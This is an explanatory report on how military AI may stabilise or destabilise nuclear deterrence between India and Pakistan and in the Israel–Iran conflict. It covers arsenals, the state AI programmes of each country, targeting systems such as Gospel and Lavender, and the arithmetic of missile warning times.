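# AI and nuclear deterrence in South Asia and the Middle East: stabilising and destabilising effects

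## What does nuclear deterrence rest on in the two regions?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. In South Asia, India and Pakistan have openly deterred each other since both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In the Middle East, only Israel has nuclear weapons, and it does not admit having them. Armed forces in both regions, and the United States in its wars there, now use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance data, choose targets and advise commanders. Some analysts expect this to make nuclear war less likely, because leaders will have more information and misread fewer situations. Others expect it to make nuclear war more likely, because software may find weapons that were previously safe from attack, or may rush leaders' decisions. Judging between these views requires some understanding of what deterrence rests on without AI, which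 differs considerably between the two regions.

### The basic terms

If India holds back from sending tanks towards Lahore because Pakistan might answer with a nuclear strike, Pakistan has deterred India. The threat works only as long as India believes that Pakistan's weapons would survive an Indian attack. Strategists therefore care less about the number of weapons a state owns than about its *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. A submarine on patrol with nuclear missiles gives a state this ability even if it has lost every airfield and missile base.

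*Counterforce* means attacks aimed at the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command, as opposed to cities. An Indian missile strike on a Pakistani warhead store, rather than on Karachi, would be counterforce. Counterforce is more humane for people in cities, but it also makes a state fear losing its second strike. A rival that gets good at it can therefore frighten its opponent into dangerous haste.

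*Strategic stability* is a condition in which no side feels pressed to strike first, so war comes only by deliberate choice. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that this should hold even in a crisis, provided both sides want to avoid war. Two hostile states that both keep missiles hidden at sea come close to this condition, since neither can escape retaliation by striking first.

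*Crisis stability*, the absence of pressure to strike first once a crisis has begun, is one part of strategic stability. It would fail if, for example, Pakistan kept all its missiles in a few garrisons that India had mapped. In a crisis, Pakistan would want to scatter or fire the missiles before India hit them, India would want to hit them before they were scattered, and each government would know what the other was thinking.

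### Snyder's paradox and the Kargil war

The American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that a safe second strike on both sides steadies the nuclear balance but makes smaller wars between the same rivals more likely. The steadier the nuclear balance, he wrote, "the lower the stability of the overall balance" at lesser levels of violence. This is the *stability–instability paradox*. If neither government believes that the other would start an all-out nuclear war, a raid or a limited land grab looks less risky to both.

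Snyder's essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror" came out in 1965 in a collection edited by Paul Seabury. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, dates it to 1961, the year of Snyder's book *Deterrence and Defense*. The idea predates both works. Johnson quotes the British strategist B. H. Liddell Hart, who argued in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely.

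Summaries of the essay often omit two points that matter in South Asia. First, Snyder's smaller wars included limited nuclear use as well as conventional fighting. Second, Snyder thought that these wars could make the nuclear stalemate itself less stable, because a state that is losing a limited war, or has just suffered a small nuclear strike, may suddenly see more danger in not striking first. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who restated the paradox, accepted the logic but warned against taking the calming effect of the stalemate for granted. Scholars still disagree about why the paradox holds when it does.

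The Kargil war is the standard example. In early 1999, less than a year after the nuclear tests, Pakistani soldiers posing as local militants crossed the Line of Control, which divides the disputed territory of Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts above the highway that supplies India's northern garrisons. India discovered them in May and fought to retake the heights with infantry, artillery and, from 26 May, aircraft. The Indian government ordered its pilots not to cross the Line of Control. In July, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, agreed to withdraw after meeting US president Bill Clinton in Washington. India counted 527 soldiers killed, while Pakistan's losses remain in dispute.

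Kargil seems to show both halves of the paradox. Pakistan took a risk, with its planners apparently thinking that nuclear weapons would protect it, and India accepted a harder and bloodier fight to keep the war small. But India and Pakistan had already fought over Kashmir in 1947 and 1965, when neither had nuclear weapons, so Kargil alone cannot show that the bomb caused the incursion. India also had a diplomatic reason for restraint, since staying on its own side of the line won it American support. And Pervez Musharraf, who commanded Pakistan's army at the time, later wrote that Pakistan's nuclear capability was not yet operational in 1999. If that is true, the stalemate rested mainly on what people believed, which may have been enough.

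Johnson reports a caution from Francesco Bailo and Benjamin Goldsmith that research on the paradox draws almost entirely on two rivalries, between the United States and the Soviet Union and between India and Pakistan. Scholars tend to interpret those cases using the theory and then count them as support for it.

### How this differs from the claim about AI

Much recent writing holds that AI is both stabilising and destabilising. The *two-sided effect of AI* is the claim that the same AI uses can both strengthen and weaken nuclear deterrence. For example, software that recognises vehicles in satellite images might show a government that its rival is not preparing an attack, but it might also show where the rival's missiles are. This claim differs from Snyder's paradox, which is that the nuclear stalemate has opposite effects on big wars and small ones, because it holds that AI can strengthen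 or weaken the stalemate itself.

The two ideas interact, which makes it hard to label a technology simply "stabilising". If AI makes both sides' second-strike forces more secure, for example through better warning, then by Snyder's logic nuclear war becomes less likely but another border war like Kargil becomes more likely. If AI makes those forces less secure, governments might become more cautious about border wars, but any war that did break out would carry more nuclear danger.

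Horowitz also links whether AI stabilises or destabilises deterrence to second-strike capability. A nuclear-armed state that is confident it can retaliate has less reason to hand dangerous tasks to machines, such as making decisions faster than humans can follow, than a state that fears for its arsenal. Horowitz presents this as an expectation and notes that the evidence needed to test it does not exist yet. It suggests that an assessment of the two regions should start with how secure each arsenal is.

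### India, Pakistan and China

The best public estimates come from Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook. They work from satellite images, official statements and the amount of bomb material each state has probably made, so the figures are quite uncertain.

| State | Warheads, January 2026 | Public position on using them first |
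|---|---|---|
| China | about 620, rising | Never |
| India | about 190, rising slowly | Never, with an exception for chemical or biological attack |
| Pakistan | about 170, steady | Reserves the right |
| Israel | about 90, steady | Does not confirm that it has any |
| Iran | none | – |

In January 2003, India set out a doctrine of *no first use*, promising to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere. It also promised that this retaliation would be massive and would inflict unacceptable damage. The government kept open the option of a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack, and in 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that what happens to the no-first-use pledge in future "depends on the circumstances". Pakistani planners have never put much trust in the pledge, but it means that India needs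 nuclear forces that can survive a first strike.

India is building up its nuclear forces, which include aircraft, land-based missiles and nuclear-armed submarines. Analysts long assumed that India stored its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which would leave some hours or days in a crisis before it could launch. Kristensen and Korda now think this is changing. India has begun to seal missiles in canisters, ready to move and fire, and may have put a small number of warheads on one submarine that makes occasional patrols. The Wire (2026) notes that SIPRI's table lists 12 deployed Indian warheads. A submarine at sea helps protect India's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it must carry its warheads with its missiles, which removes some of the delay before a launch.

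Pakistan faces a larger neighbour with stronger conventional forces, and it has made no pledge against first use. From the mid-2000s its generals worried about an Indian plan, known as Cold Start, to answer a terrorist attack with quick, shallow armoured thrusts across the border. Such an invasion might be too small for Pakistan to answer by destroying Indian cities, a gap the plan would exploit. Pakistan responded with the Nasr, a missile with a range of some 60 to 70 kilometres, which it first tested in 2011. Since 2013 Pakistan has called its policy *full spectrum deterrence*, meaning that it wants a nuclear answer to every level of Indian attack, from a tank column near the border to a full-scale war, and weapons to cover every distance.

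Under the two doctrines, one small Pakistani weapon fired at Indian tanks on Pakistani soil could lead to a large nuclear exchange. India's stated policy calls for massive retaliation, and Pakistan would still have well over a hundred warheads to reply with. Many people doubt that an Indian prime minister would order massive retaliation. Pakistan relies on this doubt when it fields short-range weapons, and India insists on its policy to try to remove it. Short-range missiles also weaken crisis stability because they have to move close to the front early in a war, where the enemy can find or overrun them. Pakistan says that its central command keeps control of them at all times. Its aircraft and land-based missiles are well established, but its sea-based force is still being developed and tested, so for now its second strike depends mostly on *mobile launchers*, vehicles that carry and fire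 a missile and survive by moving and hiding.

A *dual-capable system* is a missile, aircraft or base that can serve either conventional or nuclear missions, and many of both countries' missiles and aircraft are dual-capable. This leads to *entanglement*, the mixing of nuclear and conventional forces or command links, so that an attack on one may hit or threaten the other. A pilot sent to destroy a conventional missile battery may destroy part of the enemy's nuclear deterrent without knowing it. In May 2025, for example, the bases that India struck with conventional weapons included some that Kristensen and Korda list as having nuclear missions.

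India also has to deter China, and strengthening its position against China can unintentionally worsen Pakistan's fears. India fought a border war with China in 1962, and soldiers of the two countries killed each other in hand-to-hand fighting in the Galwan valley in 2020. China has more than three times as many warheads as India and is adding more. Over the past decade, according to Kristensen and Korda, India has put more of its nuclear investment into longer-range weapons that appear to be meant for China, although the rivalry with Pakistan still shapes its planning heavily. Pakistan cannot assume that the weapons India builds against China will be aimed only at China. Similarly, a satellite that India launches to watch Chinese missile brigades in Tibet will also pass over Pakistan.

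### Israel, Iran and the United States

Under its policy of *nuclear opacity*, Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. For decades its leaders have said that Israel will not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons into the Middle East, which commits them to very little. Outside analysts believe it has Jericho ballistic missiles, nuclear-capable fighter aircraft and, probably, cruise missiles on submarines. Kristensen and Korda also note heavier construction in 2025 at the nuclear research centre near Dimona, possibly for a new reactor to make plutonium. Israel has published no nuclear doctrine, so its neighbours have to guess what would provoke a nuclear strike. The usual guess is a threat to Israel's survival.

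Israel has been much more open about another policy, which is to stop its enemies from getting the bomb. It destroyed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Since June 2025 it has bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

Iran has no nuclear weapon. It belongs to the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which obliges it to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. But it has, or had, uranium close to weapons grade. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) puts the stock on 13 June 2025, the day the Israeli bombing began, at 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent, and reaching 60 per cent takes most of the work. According to The Journal's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all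 uranium enrichment*, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that the stock could yield as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, but that this did not mean Iran had one.

Nobody outside Iran can now say where that uranium is. The last accounts before December 2026 date from mid-November, when Iran was still refusing to let inspectors into the bombed sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Iran declared the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit on 13 June, but the war started that morning. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know the plant's exact location or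 whether it holds nuclear material. In September the agency's board referred Iran's case to the Security Council, a step it had last taken two decades earlier (ABC News, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*).

Iran says it is keeping inspectors out because what they learn could reach the United States, which sits on the IAEA's board, and be used to plan the next attack, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The United States and its European allies reply, in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), that there is no technical or safety reason to keep inspectors out and that Iran's treaty obligations are not negotiable. Iran's argument is self-serving, but it is not silly, because two nuclear-armed states have bombed the country twice.

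The United States, one of those two states, struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025 and began a much larger war alongside Israel on 28 February 2026. ABC News' *Trump says negotiating period with Iran 'could take longer' than 60 days* (2026) reports that a ceasefire and a US blockade followed. A memorandum of understanding came in June. The draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). By November, President Trump was calling the memorandum a "waste of time".

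### A nuclear pair and a nuclear monopoly

Snyder's paradox requires that neither side can disarm the other with a first strike, and that both know it. India and Pakistan roughly meet that condition. Israel and Iran do not, because Iran has no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. When Israel or the United States bombs Iran, only Iran has to consider the risk of nuclear escalation. The widespread violence below the nuclear level in the Middle East is therefore not a case of the paradox, although it resembles one, because there is no shared nuclear stalemate to cause it.

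Israel's nuclear monopoly in the Middle East has not prevented conventional attacks on the country. Egypt and Syria attacked in 1973, when Israel very probably already had a few nuclear weapons, and Iran has fired missiles directly at Israel in several rounds since April 2024. The weapons arguably kept the Arab armies' aims modest in 1973, but Egypt's planners also had an ordinary military reason to stop where they did, since further east their troops would have lost the cover of their own anti-aircraft missiles. At most, Israel's arsenal seems to deter attempts to destroy the state.

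The two regions also face different pressures towards war. Between India and Pakistan, the worry is a rush to shoot first during a crisis. In the Middle East, where only Israel has nuclear weapons, Israel has a reason to attack before a rival gets them, and the rival has a reason to hurry or to hide, even in quiet years. Crisis stability in the strict sense hardly applies to Iran, which has no nuclear weapons to use or lose. But if Iran turned the missing uranium into a handful of bombs, its arsenal would be tiny, new and perhaps easy to destroy, and both countries would have strong reasons to fire early.

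For the same reason, a strike on an Iranian centrifuge hall is not counterforce as defined above, because it destroys the means of making a weapon rather than a weapon itself. The technical work still overlaps. Software that can identify a missile launcher in the hills of western Iran could probably be trained to identify one in Balochistan, across the border in Pakistan, where the launcher might carry a nuclear warhead and Pakistan could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

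## What military AI do these states have, and how close is it to their nuclear forces?

Nobody has shown publicly that any state in South Asia or the Middle East uses AI to plan or launch a nuclear strike. Khan (2026), in *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, writes that AI is "not yet running nuclear launch systems" in South Asia. States in both regions do have AI in their conventional forces, and in India and Pakistan those forces share aircraft and bases with the nuclear forces.

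How much a system matters for deterrence depends partly on how many steps separate it from a decision to launch. Software that identifies enemy tanks is many steps away. *Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance* (ISR) is closer, because a satellite that looks for tanks may also find nuclear missiles. The warning that tells a government it is under attack is closer still, followed by the planning of nuclear strikes and then the launch order. These last three steps depend on *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), the people, sensors and links through which a state controls its nuclear weapons.

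The strength of the evidence also varies. Officers have described what the software does in service for some systems. For others, a government has only announced a plan, or an analyst has inferred from the type of aircraft that AI is probably on board. Even accounts of systems in service mostly rest on the word of armies, which may exaggerate to appear modern.

### India's nuclear command and its AI programme

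India's government last described its nuclear command in any detail in January 2003, when it set out its no-first-use doctrine. Saalman's (2026) SIPRI survey, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, still has to rely on that short statement. A civilian-led Nuclear Command Authority controls the weapons through two councils. The prime minister chairs the Political Council, the only body that can authorise a nuclear strike. The national security adviser chairs the Executive Council, which supplies information for the decision and carries out the Political Council's orders. The commander-in-chief of the Strategic Forces Command, a military officer, manages the forces. The cabinet's security committee also approved alternative chains of command for retaliation, presumably in case a first strike killed the top leaders.

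AI could become part of this structure without a change to the rule about who decides. If a language model summarised satellite reports for the Executive Council, the prime minister would still give the order, but would be relying partly on information the model had selected and condensed. There is no public evidence that this happens.

Two other bodies are responsible for India's military AI. The government created them in 2019 on the advice of a task force led by Tata Sons chairman N. Chandrasekaran, which had studied in 2018 how the armed forces should use AI. The Defence AI Council gives guidance, and the Defence AI Project Agency brings AI into defence organisations. The defence minister chairs the council and the ministry's secretary for defence production chairs the agency, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022).

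Most of the AI that Indian officers describe as in service supports conventional warfare. Much of it is *decision-support systems*, software that sorts data and suggests assessments, targets or actions to a human who decides. *AI in Modern Warfare* (Joshi, 2026) lists weather-forecasting tools, a program for collating electronic intelligence, and Trinetra, an application that gives commanders a single picture of the battlefield. The army says such tools helped it choose targets in May 2025, and one officer put their accuracy above 90 per cent, according to *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). In February 2023 the army acquired its first offensive drone swarm, which can reportedly hit armoured columns, artillery and bunkers at least 50 kilometres inside enemy territory.

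Akashteer, one of two Indian systems that provide a form of warning, is an air-defence network that combines radar pictures and helps assign targets to guns and missile batteries. South Asian Voices, an online journal of the Stimson Center in Washington, reports India's claim that Akashteer, fully AI-powered and autonomous, stopped Pakistani drones in May 2025. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of Akashteer is AI and how much is the ordinary automation that air-defence networks have used for decades.

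The other is a cheap, locally designed tool that the army says helped it to anticipate a Chinese push at Yangtse, on the disputed border in Arunachal Pradesh, in December 2022. The tool warned of soldiers on a ridge, not of missiles, and Joshi notes that observers had previously assumed the warning came from the United States. The story attracted attention because the general who told it, Dinesh Singh Rana, now heads the Strategic Forces Command. But he was recalling an earlier post, in charge of an army corps on that border, according to The CSR Journal's *Indian Army Utilizes AI to Counter Chinese Action Along LAC*.

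In *AI Already Reshaping India's Wars*, NDTV's February 2026 interview with Rana, the reporter states, without quoting Rana, that the Strategic Forces Command is part of the armed forces' shift to AI. Rana spoke of putting small AI systems in the field, joining up the three services and filtering out misinformation during a war, and described no nuclear use. A flood of false reports would certainly be a problem for a nuclear commander too, so such a filter could end up in the nuclear command, but nothing Rana said shows that it has.

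### India's plans after May 2025

The fighting with Pakistan in May 2025 sped up India's planning. By July the army had drawn up a roadmap for using AI by 2026–27, according to a *Financial Express* report based on unnamed sources (Dutta, 2025). The immediate priority was to process large volumes of information faster, using language models that condense long reports, chatbots, voice-to-text software, facial recognition and tools that spot unusual patterns. The roadmap also included drone swarms, combat simulations for training, and a combined feed from drones, satellites, aircraft and ground sensors. The combined feed matters more for deterrence than most of the list, because it could help the army follow vehicles that a single sensor would lose.

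India also plans to fast-track 52 satellites over five years, and South Asian Voices describes them as AI-based. In August 2026 the head of the air force said it was using predictive AI and digital twins (computer models of real equipment or situations) to forecast scenarios, according to Webindia123's *IAF turning to predictive AI and digital twins* (2026). In October the Indian AI company Sarvam signed a five-year agreement with the defence ministry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) reports that the company will build applications for operations, training and decision support across all three services and run them on Indian-controlled infrastructure.

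The Sarvam agreement deserves watching because "decision support" could include anything from scheduling leave to drawing up target lists. Neither announcement mentions nuclear forces. Indian officers say that commanders will keep authority over AI recommendations (Business Standard, *Command authority will remain paramount*, 2026). India told the United Nations in October that it was developing safeguards (IANS, *India developing safeguards for AI use in defence through framework for evaluation*, 2026).

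Joshi doubts that India can do all this quickly. The army, navy and air force do not yet pool their data, so one service cannot check its model's output against the others' data. In early 2026 India also had only about 38,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, while China had hundreds of thousands and the United States millions. Those are national totals, and a program that recognises launchers in photographs needs few chips once trained, so the lack of shared data is probably the more serious obstacle.

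### What SIPRI found in India's nuclear-related systems

Saalman looked for connections between AI and nuclear weapons in Indian, Chinese and American official papers, and then in technical, industry and press reports. She found barely any in the Indian official papers. In 2018 the defence ministry listed nuclear warfare among the fields in which AI might be used, but gave no details. In July 2022 the ministry's production department published a long catalogue of military AI, from robots to supply chains, that does not contain the word "nuclear". Indian envoys to the United Nations have declined to discuss the subject with Saalman. Retired officers and academics conduct most of the debate in India.

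This omission is weak evidence that a government does not use AI for nuclear planning, because one that did, or that had not yet decided, would have good reason to leave the subject out of a catalogue.

The unofficial reports yield a longer list, but few items on it have much to do with using a nuclear weapon:

- **Missile production.** In early 2025 the head of a state missile laboratory reportedly said that it used AI to streamline production of the Agni, Prithvi and Akash missiles. Saalman's source is a defence news site, Indian Defence Research Wing. Agni and Prithvi missiles can carry nuclear warheads. Saalman counts Akash as well, but it is an air-defence missile that estimates of India's arsenal normally leave out.
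- **Rafale fighters.** India's Rafales can probably deliver nuclear bombs, and Saalman links them to a French image processor that handles aerial pictures up to 100 times faster than earlier models. The trade report of that upgrade dates from November 2024, nearly two years after India received the last of its first 36 Rafales, so the Indian jets may not have it.
- **Older aircraft.** France has upgraded its own Mirage 2000s with AI, and Saalman infers that some Indian Mirages might have it too.
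- **Ships.** The Indian navy is thought to be adding AI to the software that monitors propulsion, electrical power and damage on its next warships, including nuclear vessels. That may keep a submarine at sea for longer, but it has no bearing on whether the submarine fires.
- **Drones.** India is developing a stealthy combat drone, the Ghatak, for which nobody has defined a nuclear mission, and underwater drones that could one day watch nuclear submarines.

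Saalman describes India's advances as "not strongly nuclear-related", but with potential nuclear applications later. Most of them will probably affect nuclear deterrence indirectly. For example, a Pakistani officer who sees a Rafale with better sensors cannot know whether India is using them to find radars or nuclear launchers.

The United States is far more open. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up human decision-making, with humans keeping control of any launch. The US Air Force also lists parts of its nuclear communications system where it might use AI. China publishes less, but Saalman cites reports of a group of Chinese radar satellites with onboard AI processors for identifying targets quickly. India's planners have to assume that such satellites could look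 for Indian missiles.

### Pakistan

Pakistan's National Command Authority, set up in 2000, decides on the development and use of nuclear weapons. The prime minister chairs it, and its members include senior ministers and the military chiefs. Its secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, is led by a serving general. It manages and guards the arsenal day to day and prepares plans for its use. Civilians are formally in charge, as in India, but in practice the army dominates. A constitutional amendment in November 2025 strengthened the army's position by creating a commander of strategic forces, whom the prime minister appoints from the army on the army chief's recommendation.

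The Strategic Plans Division would be the natural place for Pakistan to use AI in nuclear planning, but neither Khan nor South Asian Voices reports any AI there. The AI they describe belongs to the conventional forces, above all the air force, which opened a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020. The centre works on recognising threats automatically, combining data from several sensors, and electronic-warfare systems that adapt to enemy signals. Some Indian politicians suspect that the centre links Pakistan's forces to China's. South Asian Voices finds some research exchanges but no sign of shared operational systems or live data links. According to Khan, the army is investing in AI for surveillance, drones and cyber operations, mainly to offset India's lead.

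In February 2026 Pakistan's air force held an exercise called Golden Eagle in the south of the country to practise what it calls AI-enabled operations (military statement in Dawn, *PAF successfully completes ‘Golden Eagle’ training exercise*, 2026; state broadcaster Radio Pakistan, *PAF conducts Exercise Golden Eagle in Southern Command*, 2026). A new command centre at air headquarters in Islamabad controlled two opposing forces. Crewed jets worked alongside drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it. The air force simulated jammed and degraded conditions, in which a drone may lose contact with its operator and has to rely more on its own software.

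The exercise is good evidence that Pakistan wants military AI, but it is poor evidence of what Pakistan already has, because the military did not say which tasks the AI performed or how well it did them. The military did not mention nuclear weapons either, but the southern command's area includes Masroor air base near Karachi, where outside analysts think Pakistan keeps some of its nuclear-capable Mirage fighters.

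### Israel

Israel's best-known military AI systems recommend targets for conventional bombing. One of them, Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), recommends buildings and other structures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command Control Communications* (2025) describes it as processing battlefield data to make tactical recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's armed forces until January 2023, said that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the system produced 100 a day in the May 2021 war.

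The Israeli army's Lavender system identifies people as potential targets. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in the Israeli magazine *+972* in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored nearly everyone in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The army had checked a sample and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

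The army rejected this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It also said analysts must examine each target independently under the army's rules and international law. In both accounts, a human reviews targets before a strike, but the accounts disagree about how much that human did. If the officers are right, their checks are an extreme case of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement, made worse by pressure from superiors to produce targets quickly.

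No public evidence connects either system with Israel's nuclear weapons. Under its policy of opacity, Israel does not disclose who would order their use or what software would inform that decision. Some of the fighter types that bomb Gaza and Iran can also carry nuclear weapons, but this does not mean that nuclear missions use the same software. A foreign nuclear command has nevertheless taken notice of Gospel. Business Today's *From Maven To Gospel, AI Shifts The Frontiers Of War And Peace* (2026) reports that Rana described Gospel and Maven, the American targeting system, in a talk in New Delhi in February 2026.

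### Iran

Little is publicly known about Iran's military AI, and much of the available information comes from Iranian officers with an interest in exaggerating. The Shahed-136 attack drone, which Iran has supplied to Russia and fired at Israel, does not need AI in its basic form. It uses satellite signals and onboard motion sensors to fly to coordinates that its crew sets before launch. Ukrainian specialists have found AI chips in wreckage of later Russian versions, but that does not show that Iran builds them into its own. Iranian officers have said that AI helps plan the route of the Abu Mahdi naval cruise missile, but outsiders have had little chance to check this.

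The evidence on cyber operations is better, because American companies can see how Iranian hackers use their products. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed hackers it tracked. They used it to research defence organisations, look for software weaknesses and write deceptive messages. In October 2024 OpenAI said a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards had asked ChatGPT about the controllers that run water systems and factories. Both companies thought at the time that the models had saved the hackers effort without giving them new abilities, but models have improved a great deal since then.

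Iran has no nuclear weapons, so AI cannot influence a decision to launch them. Its AI would affect nuclear deterrence mainly if it helped Iranian weapons or hackers reach Israel's nuclear forces, and there is no publicly known case of this.

### Distance from the launch decision

The table lists the main uses in order, starting with those furthest from a launch decision. "In use" means that the armed forces concerned, or people who served in them, say the system is in use.

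| Step | State | Use of AI | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the sequence | India | Streamlining missile production | Press report of an official's remarks |
| Outside the sequence | Iran | Language models for hacking | Reported by Google and OpenAI |
| Conventional targeting | Israel | Gospel and Lavender | In use; army disputes officers' account of Lavender |
| Conventional targeting | India | Target selection; drone swarms | In use |
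| Conventional targeting | Pakistan | Drones teamed with crewed jets | Practised in February 2026 |
| Conventional targeting | Iran | Cruise-missile route planning | Claimed by Iranian officers |
| Surveillance | India | Trinetra battlefield picture | In use |
| Surveillance | India | 52 satellites | Announced plan |
| Surveillance | India | Faster image processing on Rafales | Inference |
| Surveillance | Pakistan | Combining data from several sensors | Under development |
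| Warning | India | Prediction of Chinese troop movements | In use in 2022, on the border only |
| Warning | India | Akashteer air-defence network | In use; share of AI unclear |
| Nuclear planning | United States | Faster staff work and advice at Strategic Command | Announced plan |
| Nuclear planning | India, Pakistan, Israel | None known | No public evidence |
| Launch | All nuclear-armed states above | None known | No public evidence |

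## Does AI in warning and command give leaders more time or less?

An early-warning system uses radars, and sometimes satellites, to detect missiles in flight so that leaders learn of an attack before the missiles land. AI could speed up parts of this work. There is no known case of it doing so in the nuclear forces of either region, so the argument over whether it would give leaders more time or less rests mostly on arithmetic and Cold War experience.

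### Missile flight times

Three physicists, Mian, Rajaraman and Ramana (2003), in *Early Warning in South Asia*, calculated how long missiles would take to fly between India and Pakistan. A ballistic missile burns its engine for about a minute, coasts through space in an arc, and then falls through the atmosphere for roughly another minute. Over short distances the coasting time is approximately

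T ≈ (2R / v) × √(d / R)

where d is the distance to the target, R is the Earth's radius (6,370 kilometres) and v is the speed needed to escape the Earth's gravity (11.2 kilometres per second). Because of the square root, flight time shrinks more slowly than distance. Sargodha, a Pakistani air base, is only about 7 per cent as far from New Delhi as American missile fields were from Soviet targets, but the flight would take about a quarter as long.

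| Launch site and target | Distance | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| Sargodha to New Delhi | 581 km | 8 minutes |
| Agra to Lahore | 608 km | 8 minutes |
| Agra to Karachi | 1,128 km | 10 minutes |
| Sargodha to Mumbai | 1,470 km | 11 minutes |
| Near Karachi to Thiruvananthapuram | 2,000 km | 13 minutes |

These times assume the most fuel-efficient path. An attacker could cover 600 kilometres in about five minutes by firing a longer-range missile on a flatter path. The arms-control specialist Jeffrey Lewis, in *Night of Murder*, gives similar figures for particular missiles: about seven minutes for a Pakistani Shaheen to reach New Delhi, and under six for an Indian Pralay to reach Islamabad.

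Iranian missiles have further to travel, and the same formula gives flight times of about 10 minutes for 1,000 kilometres and 11 for 1,500, a range that roughly covers the distance from western Iran to Israel's cities. Israel's civil-defence alerts fit this estimate. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF Home Front Command set to alter warning times for Iranian attacks*, civilians get about 10 minutes to reach shelter once the army detects a launch, and sirens sound 90 seconds before impact.

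The Jerusalem Post reported that the army also tried to warn people 18 to 30 minutes ahead, when it saw Iranian crews preparing to fire, but soon cut this back after failures. Watching launchers can therefore give people more time than speeding up a radar, but less reliably. Even alerts sent after a launch vary in timing. One evening they came only one to three minutes before the sirens, instead of the usual four to eight, and the army blamed operational factors, according to another report in The Times of Israel.

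An attacker can also shorten the warning time by choosing a faster weapon. In April 2024 Iran fired drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles at Israel, and few got through. In its next attack, that October, it used only ballistic missiles. Their short flight time gave Israel less warning, as FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025) points out.

### From launch to decision

An alarm has to pass through several hands before a leader can act on it. Mian and colleagues set out the American procedure for a Soviet missile with a 30-minute flight, using a reconstruction by the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair:

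1. **Detection.** A satellite picks up the heat of the launch after about half a minute. A ground station takes another 15 seconds to pass on the signal.
2. **Assessment.** The commander of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) has three minutes to say how believable the alarm is. Staff telephone the ground station to rule out a fault, and ask intelligence analysts whether the political situation makes an attack plausible.
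3. **Briefing.** After about four minutes the alarm starts to move up to the defence secretary and the president. Radars may or may not have confirmed it by then.
4. **Decision.** The president has about 10 minutes to decide. Sending the order takes two minutes, and getting the missiles out of their silos takes another three or so.

Russia's procedure left its leaders only three minutes to talk.

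In South Asia, detection alone would take up much of a missile's flight, and AI can do little to shorten that delay. If India placed one of its Israeli-made Green Pine radars at Ambala, north of New Delhi, the radar would detect a missile from Sargodha about 90 seconds after launch, once the missile had climbed above the radar's horizon. A satellite would add only 30 to 60 seconds of warning, because it cannot reliably see the missile's heat until the missile clears the clouds.

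AI could save the most time in assessment. If India allowed three minutes for assessment, as the American procedure did, it would have three and a half minutes left to brief the prime minister, decide and send an order on the ordinary eight-minute path, and half a minute on the flat five-minute path. If software cut assessment to 10 seconds, India would have more than six minutes on the first path and more than three on the second. That would be a significant gain, as Russia's leaders had only three minutes. But in the American procedure, people used the three minutes of assessment to phone each other and find out whether the machine was wrong. Software can save time safely if it does the same checks faster, but not if it replaces the phone calls, because that removes a check.

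Faster assessment also doesn't shorten the time it takes to find and brief the prime minister, who may be asleep or travelling. In 2002 India's prime minister could not make a direct phone call from his official aircraft, according to a report cited in *Possession and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons in South Asia* (Rajaraman, Ramana and Mian, 2002). Communications have improved since, but Lewis still thinks it "extremely unlikely" that a warning would reach either country's prime minister before the missile struck.

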